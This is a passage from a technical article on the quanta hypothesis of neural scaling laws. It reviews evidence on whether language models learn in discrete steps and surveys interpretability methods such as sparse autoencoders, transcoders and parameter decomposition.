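The experimenters drew subtasks from a power law with α set to 0.4. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the inputs, and the rarest made up roughly one in 17,000. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for up to 200,000 steps. Each step used 20,000 fresh inputs, so the most common subtask appeared almost 7,000 times per step and the rarest about once. In separate runs, they kept the network large and trained it on a fixed set of between 10,000 and 5 million examples.

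The loss on each subtask stayed roughly flat and then dropped. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, the most common after about a thousand steps and much rarer ones after about a hundred thousand. Averaged over all subtasks, the loss fell smoothly and approximately as a power law. Networks also learned more subtasks when they were larger or had more training data, and most subtasks had a rough threshold of network size or data below which the network failed and above which it succeeded.

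The exponents did not always match the theory. With α = 0.4, the predicted exponent for training steps was 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Part of the reason is that the number of steps needed to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81, not −1 as the theory assumes, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. By the derivation above, this would raise the exponent only to 0.35. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the theory assumes infinitely many, ever rarer quanta, while this problem had 500 subtasks. As a network nears the end of a finite list, its loss falls faster than a power law.

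Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α. The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, perhaps because size affects both how well a network trains and how much it can hold. The exponent for data was also much too high when α was small. They traced this to stopping each run when its average loss on new examples was lowest, sometimes before the network had learned every subtask it could. When they counted the subtasks that it learned later, the number grew with the data approximately as predicted.

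The experiment shows that a neural network can learn in sudden steps while its average loss follows a smooth power law. It is much weaker evidence that this happens with language, because the experimenters built in the separate subtasks, the power law in how often each one appears, and the rule that each input involves only one subtask.

The choice of parity also favoured sudden learning. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can do no better than chance, because the third is equally likely to make the total odd or even. By contrast, a model that can close only nearby brackets already makes better predictions than one that can't close any. Many language skills probably allow this kind of partial progress.

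### How sudden is sudden?

Nanda argues that the drops are sudden because the parts of a circuit often help only in combination. For example, a model can continue a repeated phrase using two parts. One records which token came before each position, and the other uses this record to find what followed the current token last time. Early in training, improving either part alone hardly reduces the loss. As one part improves, improving the other reduces the loss more, so learning speeds up.

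Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solved the equations for a simple version of such feedback. In their model, the strength *R*ₖ of skill number *k* is the product of two parameters, and gradient descent changes each at a rate proportional to the other. When both are tiny, both barely move. If full strength is 1, the strength after training time *T* is

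Rₖ = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1) e^(−2η pₖ T)),

where R₀ is the strength at the start and η sets the size of the training steps. This is an S-shaped curve, which stays near zero, rises and levels off at 1. The use frequency appears only in the product pₖT, so a skill that is one tenth as common follows the same curve ten times more slowly.

Nam and colleagues compared the model with a two-layer network learning five parity subtasks. After they fitted one constant to a network that learned a single subtask, the formula predicted when the five-subtask network would begin to learn each subtask. Similar fits suggested that the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per subtask. They also trained a transformer, the architecture of most language models, on the same problem. The time at which it began to learn a subtask grew as k^(α+1), as the theory predicts.

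This success supports the predicted order and timing of learning, but in the formula each skill grows gradually rather than in an all-or-nothing step. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that each skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength. By the time the network has 1,000 skills above 95% of full strength, more than 800 others are between 5% and 95%. If the skills started weaker, fewer would be in this range, but some still would be. A string of ones and zeros therefore only roughly describes what such a network has learned, though the loss still falls with the predicted exponent of α/(α+1).

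The real networks took longer than the formula predicted to finish learning a subtask, because several neurons contributed to each one and matured at different times. But when the number of examples limited learning, the networks learned more abruptly than predicted, possibly because they treated a handful of examples of a rare subtask as noise. Nam and colleagues note that their model cannot represent complex interactions among skills. In their equations, no two skills are ever active on the same input, so each skill develops independently.

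### Power laws without quanta

A power law in loss can also arise without all-or-nothing learning. *Kernel regression* is an older statistical method that predicts the value at a new point from the values at known points, giving more weight to more similar points. A formula called the kernel measures similarity. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) splits the function to be learned into independent patterns called eigenmodes, as physicists split the motion of a chain of atoms into waves. The total error is the sum of the errors on the eigenmodes.

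Each eigenmode has an eigenvalue, which depends on the kernel and the data. As the training set grows, the error shrinks proportionally faster on eigenmodes with large eigenvalues, so the method learns them first. If the eigenvalues and the strengths of the eigenmodes in the target function both follow power laws, the total error does too. This closely parallels the quanta model, with eigenmodes in place of quanta. The same analysis applies to some neural networks, because training an extremely wide network is equivalent to a form of kernel regression. Bordelon and colleagues found that their theory accurately predicted the errors of wide but finite networks, including one trained on images of handwritten digits.

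However, the error on a single eigenmode falls gradually, eventually in proportion to 1/D². Distinct stages of learning appear in certain cases with high-dimensional inputs, but even then an eigenmode is a pattern in the function the method learns and need not correspond to any separable part of a network. Hutter's memoriser, an even simpler example, learns in all-or-nothing steps and produces a power law, but it contains only a table of answers.

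So a power law in loss is, at most, evidence that there are many things to learn and that their importance falls off as a power law. It does not show that a network learns each one suddenly, let alone that it stores each one in its own component. Rival theories do not use quanta. For example, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use two measurable statistics of text to predict how loss falls as training data increases, in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

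### A list of objects to study

If the hypothesis is true of language models, interpretability researchers would have definite objects to look for. Each quantum would be larger than a neuron and smaller than the whole network, and would account for a known share of the network's predictions. Michaud and colleagues compare this middle level to statistical physics, which connects the motion of molecules to the behaviour of a gas, and to Marvin Minsky's proposal in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many mindless agents.

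Knowing how often a skill is used might also help researchers forecast when a network will learn it. If researchers knew that a skill helps with one prediction in a billion, and that networks need about 100 examples to learn a skill, they could expect the skill to appear after about 100 billion training examples. Nam and colleagues made such predictions for parity subtasks, but they knew every frequency in advance.

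The scaling derivation does not help researchers find the quanta, because the symbols *n* and *p*ₖ count skills and their uses, and no step refers to particular weights or activations. Finding the quanta requires a separate method. Michaud and colleagues tried grouping predictions by the similarity of their gradients, but *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) observes that the groups often do not correspond to skills a person can interpret.

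Researchers could at least use the list to decide where to begin. With α = 0.5, the 100 most used quanta would cover about 92% of a model's predictions, so researchers could explain most of what the model does by explaining those 100. With α = 0.076, the first 100 would cover only about a third of predictions, and even the first million would leave about a third unexplained.

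## Whether language models learn in discrete steps

Premise 2 is harder to test on language models because ordinary text, unlike the parity problem, is not already divided into subtasks. Researchers have mostly had to infer whether models learn in steps from how loss changes as the models grow or train.

### One curve for each token

Michaud and colleagues studied seven models from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. The seven models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. The researchers recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of new text. Across the six smallest models, the average loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend.

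The histogram of language models' losses on individual tokens does not have the two peaks that the simplest version of the quanta model predicts. In that version, every token needs one quantum and has a loss of either *a* or *b*. In the real histogram, losses near zero are by far the most common, and more so in larger models, but the remaining losses are spread widely. Tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits contribute most of the average loss.

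That alone is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since some tokens could be harder than others to guess without the relevant quantum. Following a single token across all seven models is more informative. On some tokens the loss stays high up to a certain model size and then drops almost to zero, but on most it falls at several sizes. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Michaud says that the sharp drops seem more often to involve facts. The smooth curves seem to occur on tokens that no single piece of knowledge would be enough to predict, where many rough heuristics may each help a little.

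Michaud and colleagues reply that the tokens whose loss falls smoothly are polygenic, meaning that several quanta contribute to each prediction. For example, if knowing the grammar, the document's topic and the writer's style each lowers the loss on a token by one bit, and models learn these three quanta at 50 million, 500 million and 5 billion parameters, the loss falls in three steps, say from 6 bits to 3. If thirty quanta each lowered the loss by a tenth of a bit instead, the steps would be too small to see.

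This reply may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because a theorist who can choose how many quanta a token needs, and how much each one lowers the loss, can fit almost any falling curve. Michaud has shared this worry that polygenic tokens are an ad hoc fix to the theory.

The sharp curves are also weaker evidence than they look. Each Pythia model is on average about 2.6 times the size of the one before, so an improvement spread over a doubling in size could appear as a single jump. Training is also partly random, and Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each size. Among 10 million curves, a pattern that arises by chance on one token in 100,000 will appear about 100 times. They acknowledge that noise could have produced the sharp drops and suggest checking with several runs per size.

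### When the scoring makes the jump

Other researchers have looked for abilities that emerge on whole tasks as models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict these abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the jumps in performance come from the researcher's choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score.

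Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to the right answer to a question and 41% to a wrong one. If the researcher counts only the most probable answer, the model scores zero. A slightly better model that assigns 41% to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one gets full marks, even though the loss on the right answer has fallen only from 1.32 bits to 1.29.

One question that flips like this won't make the score on a whole test jump unless many others flip at about the same model size. Long answers are a more general cause of sudden jumps. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit number right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole number right with probability p¹⁰. As *p* rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. It looks as though the model has suddenly learned arithmetic, although it improved steadily on every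 digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead, the GPT-3 models' sudden improvement on arithmetic became smooth.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is 7000 less than the correct 9724. This is a fair defence of exact scoring for someone who wants to use the model as a calculator. But the quanta hypothesis is about loss, so a jump that appears in accuracy but not in loss is no evidence for quanta.

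Schaeffer also told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". But the metric argument is based on comparisons between models of different sizes, so it isn't evidence about whether the parts of one model produce something together that they would not produce separately.

Multiple-choice tests are harder for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain, because the answer is a single letter and small errors cannot multiply over a long string. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and compared them by average loss instead of size (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). On eight of twelve tests, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two sets of maths word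 problems), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 in natural-logarithm units (3.2 bits). The threshold was the same for models of different sizes.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam collections, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, with continuous metrics, including the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Both metrics showed the same threshold. The Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to a wrong option scores 2, while a model that gives 25% to each option scores 0.75, even though it doesn't favor the right option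 either.

So the choice of metric can't explain every threshold. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) comes to the same view, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks during training. But after the threshold, the scores of Du and colleagues' models rose gradually as their loss fell further, rather than jumping to a high level. This pattern could appear if a model had to learn something that every question requires before it could benefit from the many separate facts it knew.

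### The same size, different seeds

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one task, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

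At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, those that had largely failed and those that could do the longer sums. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, while the average rose much more smoothly. Someone who trained one network per size might therefore see a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

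The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so exact scoring had not created them. They also found a real minimum size, since networks with only one layer never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they did perfectly on sums of the lengths they had trained on.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a trained one, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, and scrambled its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models failed to give an answer in the required form. At 10%, some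 runs still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%. The losses on the answers also formed clusters at 10%, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a single peak. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better.

Models that differed only in their random seed either had the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in the right form or lacked it. This is better evidence for all-or-nothing learning than a jump between two model sizes, and the ability is a plausible example of a quantum. However, the distribution of training loss across the same 80 runs had one smooth peak. Averaging over so many tokens could hide clusters on particular tokens, or most of what the models learned may not have split in this way.

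The same experiments count against another part of the quanta hypothesis, that networks learn quanta in a fixed order and that size determines how far they get. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. In English, "The dog that can bark has slept" becomes "Has the dog that can bark slept?", which requires moving the main auxiliary verb. The training examples were also consistent with a superficial rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. On test sentences where the rules disagreed, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so these networks had learned a rule thoroughly, but not all had learned the same one. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently, an in-between state that premise 2 excludes.

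These results also complicate the check Michaud and colleagues proposed, which was to train several runs at each size and see whether the average loss on a token falls smoothly. Suppose the loss on a token is 5 bits without a certain quantum and 1 bit with it, and the share of runs that learn the quantum rises from 10% to 90% over some range of sizes. The average loss falls smoothly from 4.6 bits to 1.4, although no run has a loss between 1 and 5, so researchers would have to look at the separate runs.

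### Gradual change beneath a sudden drop

Even a sudden drop in loss within one training run can follow a long period of gradual change in the weights. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied single parity problems of the kind that Michaud and colleagues later combined into 500 subtasks. In one problem, the network received 50 bits and had to learn which three determined the answer, out of 19,600 possible combinations. The loss hardly changed for a long time, then fell rapidly.

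Training does not seem to find the right three bits by random search, which would sometimes succeed early. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues found an explanation in the gradient. At the start of training, the gradient on a weight attached to one of the three relevant bits depends on how strongly the network's response correlates with the parity of the other two. For a weight attached to an irrelevant bit, it depends on the correlation with the parity of four bits, the three relevant ones and the irrelevant one. In the cases they could analyse, the correlation with the smaller group is stronger. The relevant weights therefore get a slightly larger push from the first step, but the network's answers remain close to guesses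 until those weights have grown enough. When they tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, they saw steady progress throughout the flat part of the loss curve.

In the interview, Michaud accepts this picture, describing training as a smooth walk through the space of possible weights. Michaud says one could always define a measure of progress that changes steadily, such as the distance to a set of weights that carries out the algorithm. By "discrete" Michaud means that the parts of an algorithm either work together well enough to lower the loss or do not, with only a short period in between. Michaud's example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence, which language models seem to acquire quite abruptly. On this reading, premise 2 is about a network's predictions, not its weights, so a researcher who examined a network during the flat part of the loss curve could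 find a half-built component.

A model can also change abruptly while its loss curve stays smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, including measures of word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at about the same point in training, while the loss curve had no visible bend. The shape of a loss curve is therefore an unreliable guide to what happens inside the network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

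### Checking the exponents

The quanta hypothesis also predicts that if the reducible loss falls with exponent α as parameters increase, it will fall with the smaller exponent α/(α+1) as data increase.

The best-known measurements come from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of several hundred language models with the formula

L = E + A N^(−α) + B D^(−δ).

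Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and *A* and *B* are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained α = 0.34 for parameters and δ = 0.28 for data. The quanta model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), or about 0.25, which is fairly close to 0.28. But in 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and repeated it, obtaining 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With the new α, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, which is much too low. It also wrongly predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent, since α/(α+1) is always smaller than α.

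In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) find that the formula itself often fits worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. They also warn that leaving out the constant *E* can reduce an exponent to less than half its proper value. This probably explains much of the gap between Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 and the earlier figure of 0.076. In the quanta model, cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 870 times as many quanta if the exponent is 0.34, but about 14 trillion times as many if it is 0.076.

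For the Pythia models, the prediction is instead too high. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. They also collected exponents from earlier studies and judged them too messy to settle the question.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" makes one attempt to measure directly how often each quantum, or discrete learned skill, is used. It groups tokens on which a small Pythia model had similar gradients, treats each group as a quantum, and checks how quickly the groups shrink from the largest to the smallest. The theory predicted a power law with exponent −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity problem, where the exponent was set to −1.4 in advance, the same method returned about −1.1, so the agreement on language is very weak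 support for the theory.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), by Ziming Liu, Michaud and colleagues, proposes a correction to the data exponent. The original derivation assumes that each quantum is learned independently of the others, and that one used half as often takes twice as long to learn. Liu and colleagues observed instead that one skill often begins to improve just as another is completed. They suggest that skills compete for a limited training resource, so a rare skill improves faster once the common ones stop using it. In the simplest version, every skill takes the same time to learn, so the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of training steps, and the exponent for steps is α instead of α/(α+1).

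When a model sees each example only once, steps and data increase together, so the revised prediction for the re-fitted Chinchilla data is 0.35, close to the measured 0.37. The revision also agrees with the parity experiment, where rare subtasks took less time than their frequency implied, but it slightly increases the error for Pythia. If the true amount of competition can be anything from none to complete, the theory allows any exponent from α/(α+1) to α, so a measurement in that range is no longer a strong test of it.

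### Other routes to a power law

Besides kernel regression, another rival account of the power law treats learning as approximating a smooth function. Sharma and Kaplan (2022), in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, suppose that the data lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with *d* dimensions. A network with *N* parameters in effect divides the surface into about *N* regions, each with sides proportional to N^(−1/d), and fits a simple function in each. If that function is linear, the error is proportional to the square of the side. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, and so to N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.34 would mean about 12 dimensions. In this account, a larger network represents the same function at a higher resolution rather than learning additional things, so it improves gradually.

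Superposition gives a different reason for smooth improvement. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore (2025) consider a network that represents all its features, but in too few dimensions, so that they interfere. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference causes most of the loss, doubling the network's width halves the reducible loss. As Cagnetta and colleagues note, the power law appears even if the frequencies of the features do not follow one. When designers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³, which gives a parameter exponent of about 1/3, close to Chinchilla's. Small models would then have almost the same features as large models, but with more interference, so a list of ones and zeros would describe small models badly.

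Work by Barkeshli and colleagues bears on a different assumption, that the power law in loss comes from a power law in the data. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, with every pair of points equally likely to be linked. Each point had about 13 neighbours on average, with little variation. They generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour, each equally likely, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point. Nothing in the graph or the walks followed a power law, yet the loss fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. If the individual links are what the transformer has to learn, they are all used about equally often, and the quanta model would not predict this curve.

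The result means that a power law in loss isn't enough to infer that the frequencies at which quanta are used also follow a power law. It doesn't refute the quanta hypothesis for language, where power laws such as Zipf's are common and the exponents are much lower.

Cagnetta and colleagues come closest to calculating the exponents of real models. They start from the fact that words tell us less about one another the further apart they are. Suppose the correlation between tokens at a distance of *n* falls as n^(−β). In a training set of *D* tokens, random fluctuations in the counts are about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect the correlation only if n^(−β) is larger than that. The greatest usable distance is therefore

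n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

Text is also easier to predict with more of the preceding text. If the remaining uncertainty falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ), substituting n* for n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents without fitting the scaling law. For a collection of simple children's stories, they found γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a data exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the data exponent was 0.141. Both data exponents agreed with the losses of models they trained on these texts, with no adjustable parameters. The quanta model has had no comparable success on language, because its α comes from the scaling curves it is supposed to explain.

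In this theory, more data mostly lets a model use context from further back. With β = 0.88, doubling the distance takes about 3.4 times as much text. A model that learned to close nearby brackets first and more distant ones later, rather than all of them in a single step, would fit the theory well. Each distance has its own data threshold, somewhat like the threshold for a quantum, so the two theories are not complete opposites. Cagnetta and colleagues tested distances of only a few tens of tokens, and the theory does not cover the effect of network size. It is unclear whether it holds for the largest models, which train on trillions of tokens.

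### The weak quanta hypothesis

A more modest claim is consistent with most of this evidence. Under the *weak quanta hypothesis*, not everything a network learns has to be all-or-nothing, but much of its knowledge still consists of many distinct pieces, some far more useful than others, and larger networks do better largely because they acquire more of the rare ones. The sharp Pythia curves for facts and the split among Zhao and colleagues' runs fit this version, and smooth curves don't contradict it. But it no longer justifies describing a network as a string of ones and zeros, and it doesn't by itself yield an exact scaling law.

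In the January 2026 essay, Michaud admits that no clean experiment could refute the strong version. Many small quanta might always underlie a smooth curve, and an exponent that doesn't match the prediction might come from quanta that differ in size, depend on one another or compete during training. To test the strong version, researchers would need to identify a model's quanta without looking at its loss curves, then predict which tokens' losses should fall together and at what model size.

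## Methods for splitting a trained network into components

Researchers can look for components in a trained network without using its loss curves. Their methods differ mainly in whether they divide the network's predictions, activations or weights. Another approach is to train the network differently so that it is easier to split.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping a model's predictions using the gradient of the loss on each token. This gradient has one number per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Two tokens' gradients should be large for the same weights and point in similar directions if the model uses the same mechanism to predict both tokens, and should hardly overlap if it uses different mechanisms.

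Suppose a model has four weights, two in a counter and two in a bracket-closer. Two tokens that the model predicts using the counter might have the gradients (3, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, 0), while one that it predicts using the bracket-closer might have (0, 0, 1, 2). The cosine of the angle between the first two gradients is 0.99, so they point in almost the same direction. The cosine of the angle between either of them and the third is zero.

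The researchers applied this to the smallest Pythia model. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 90%. They reasoned that nobody can sort predictions by mechanism if the model has no mechanism for them, and that easy tokens are more likely to depend on a single quantum. They left out tokens that completed a three-token phrase from earlier in the document, because these were very common and the method grouped them badly. They then measured the angle between every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs, and used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups.

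With 400 groups, one contained predictions that continued a numbered sequence, although the numbers differed. Another contained predictions of line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Most groups contained predictions of a single token, but the model usually made them for the same reason. In a model trained on simple children's stories, one group contained predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained predictions of a noun the story had already mentioned. Some groups had no theme the researchers could recognise.

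The algorithm puts every token in exactly one group, which assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. They also chose the number of groups, 400, themselves rather than inferring it from the data. And by selecting easy tokens, they excluded the harder ones, which contribute most of the average loss.

Even a perfect group would only be a list of occasions on which the model uses some skill. Researchers would know where to look, but not which weights carry out the skill or how. They use the other methods to look for the mechanism itself.

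### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Let *x* be the list of activations at one place in the model for one token. The dictionary contains *M* directions, d₁ to d_M, usually many more than there are numbers in *x*. The autoencoder calculates a strength fᵢ for each direction, which can be zero or positive, and adds up the results:

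x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Here *b* is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for calculating the strengths so as to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M).

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths.

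The earlier example of three features in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, shows why the penalty is necessary. The three directions add up to zero, so if the activations equal d₁, the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both reproduce them exactly. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty selects the answer with a single feature. This is the right choice only if features are rarely active together.

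Autoencoders have worked on much larger models than gradient clustering has. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and when the researchers held its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. But about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

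A feature can be easy to recognise even when the dictionary as a whole leaves a lot out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. Replacing the real activations of a single layer with the autoencoder's output raised GPT-4's loss to the level it would have had after 10% of its training computation. A model with that loss is still capable, because loss falls slowly late in training, but the replacement cancelled the improvement from the other 90% of the computation.

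An autoencoder also leaves out how the model computes each layer from the one before. It might find a feature for "inside a bracket" in one layer and a feature for "about to close a bracket" in a later one, without showing whether the model used the first to compute the second.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transformer layer consists of *attention*, which moves information between token positions, and an *MLP*, which processes each position separately. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each of its features therefore describes a small step of computation, in which a pattern in the input adds a fixed direction to the output. A feature in a *cross-layer transcoder* reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so it can represent a step that the original model spreads over several layers.

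In 2025, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model produces particular answers. They replaced all of the model's MLPs with a transcoder to create a *replacement model*, whose errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's about half the time.

To study one prompt, the researchers corrected the replacement by adding its error back in at every layer, so that its output exactly matched the original model's. They also fixed the attention pattern, which says how much each position draws on each earlier one, to the original model's values. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. An *attribution graph* shows the features active on the prompt as points and these effects as lines between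 them. The researchers then removed the points and lines that had little influence on the answer.

For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step.

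The researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The corrections limit what even a good graph explains. The added errors are parts of the computation that no feature describes, and because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph can't explain why the model attended where it did.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a transcoder may work differently from the MLP it imitates even when their outputs match, because it is a different kind of function and usually much wider. Suppose an MLP computes sums and a transcoder stores a table of them. The two agree on every sum in the table, but someone who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model looks sums up.

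### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues have developed several versions of the method. One early version was too fragile to use on larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) improved on it but reported tests only on toy models. The 2026 version decomposes a small language model.

A model's weights are arranged in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The method writes each matrix *W* as a sum of the simplest possible matrices, plus a remainder:

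W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each term uᵢvᵢᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix. It takes the dot product of its input with v and multiplies u by the result. For example, if v is (1, 2) and u is (3, 1), the input (1, 1) gives a dot product of 3 and an output of (9, 3). Every other input also gives a multiple of (3, 1). One MLP matrix in the test model has about 2.4 million entries, but 3,840 numbers fully describe a rank-one matrix of the same shape.

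Bushnaq and colleagues call these terms *subcomponents*, because one mechanism may include several of them from different matrices. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, just as a dictionary can have more features than a layer has dimensions.

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. The method selects one by imposing four requirements:

- *Parameter-faithful*: the components add up to the original weights.
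- *Minimal*: as few components as possible matter on any one input.
- *Mechanistically faithful*: the components that matter on an input are enough to produce the model's output, whichever of the others are present.
- *Simple*: each component does as little as possible.

The remainder Δ guarantees that the sum is exact, and training keeps Δ small. For minimality, a helper network takes the model's activations as input and gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 means researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent at that token without changing the output, and 1 means they must keep it. Training penalises high values. The helper has roughly 540 million parameters for a test model of 67 million.

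### Removing parts in the worst combination

Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest of the four to achieve. Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and checking whether the output changes can miss important parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part raises the score of the word "her" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unimportant, although removing either one alone would change the output a lot.

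A decomposition could also pass the obvious test while containing no information about how the model works. It could have a separate component for each training example, which produces the right output on that example and is labeled unimportant on all others. This lookup table would fail if a few of the supposedly unimportant components stayed switched on, because they would interfere with the answer.

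The method therefore multiplies each subcomponent by a number called a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where *g* is its causal importance and *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent may be present, absent or partly present. The output should stay the same for every choice of *r*.

With thousands of subcomponents, there are too many combinations to try them all. The 2025 version tried random combinations, which mostly test the average case. The newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a search that adjusts the values of *r* step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. If the search can produce errors by changing a part labeled "unimportant", training has to relabel that part "important" or divide the weights differently.

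The method needs a separate penalty to encourage simplicity because a single rank-one matrix can still do two jobs. The researchers found subcomponents that seemed to do one thing when their reading was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. The method therefore gives a subcomponent that matters on *s* tokens a penalty of about s log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent that matters on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,610, while two that each matter on 256 have a combined penalty of about 4,100. Splitting a subcomponent lowers the penalty whenever its two jobs occur on different tokens.

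### The test on a small language model

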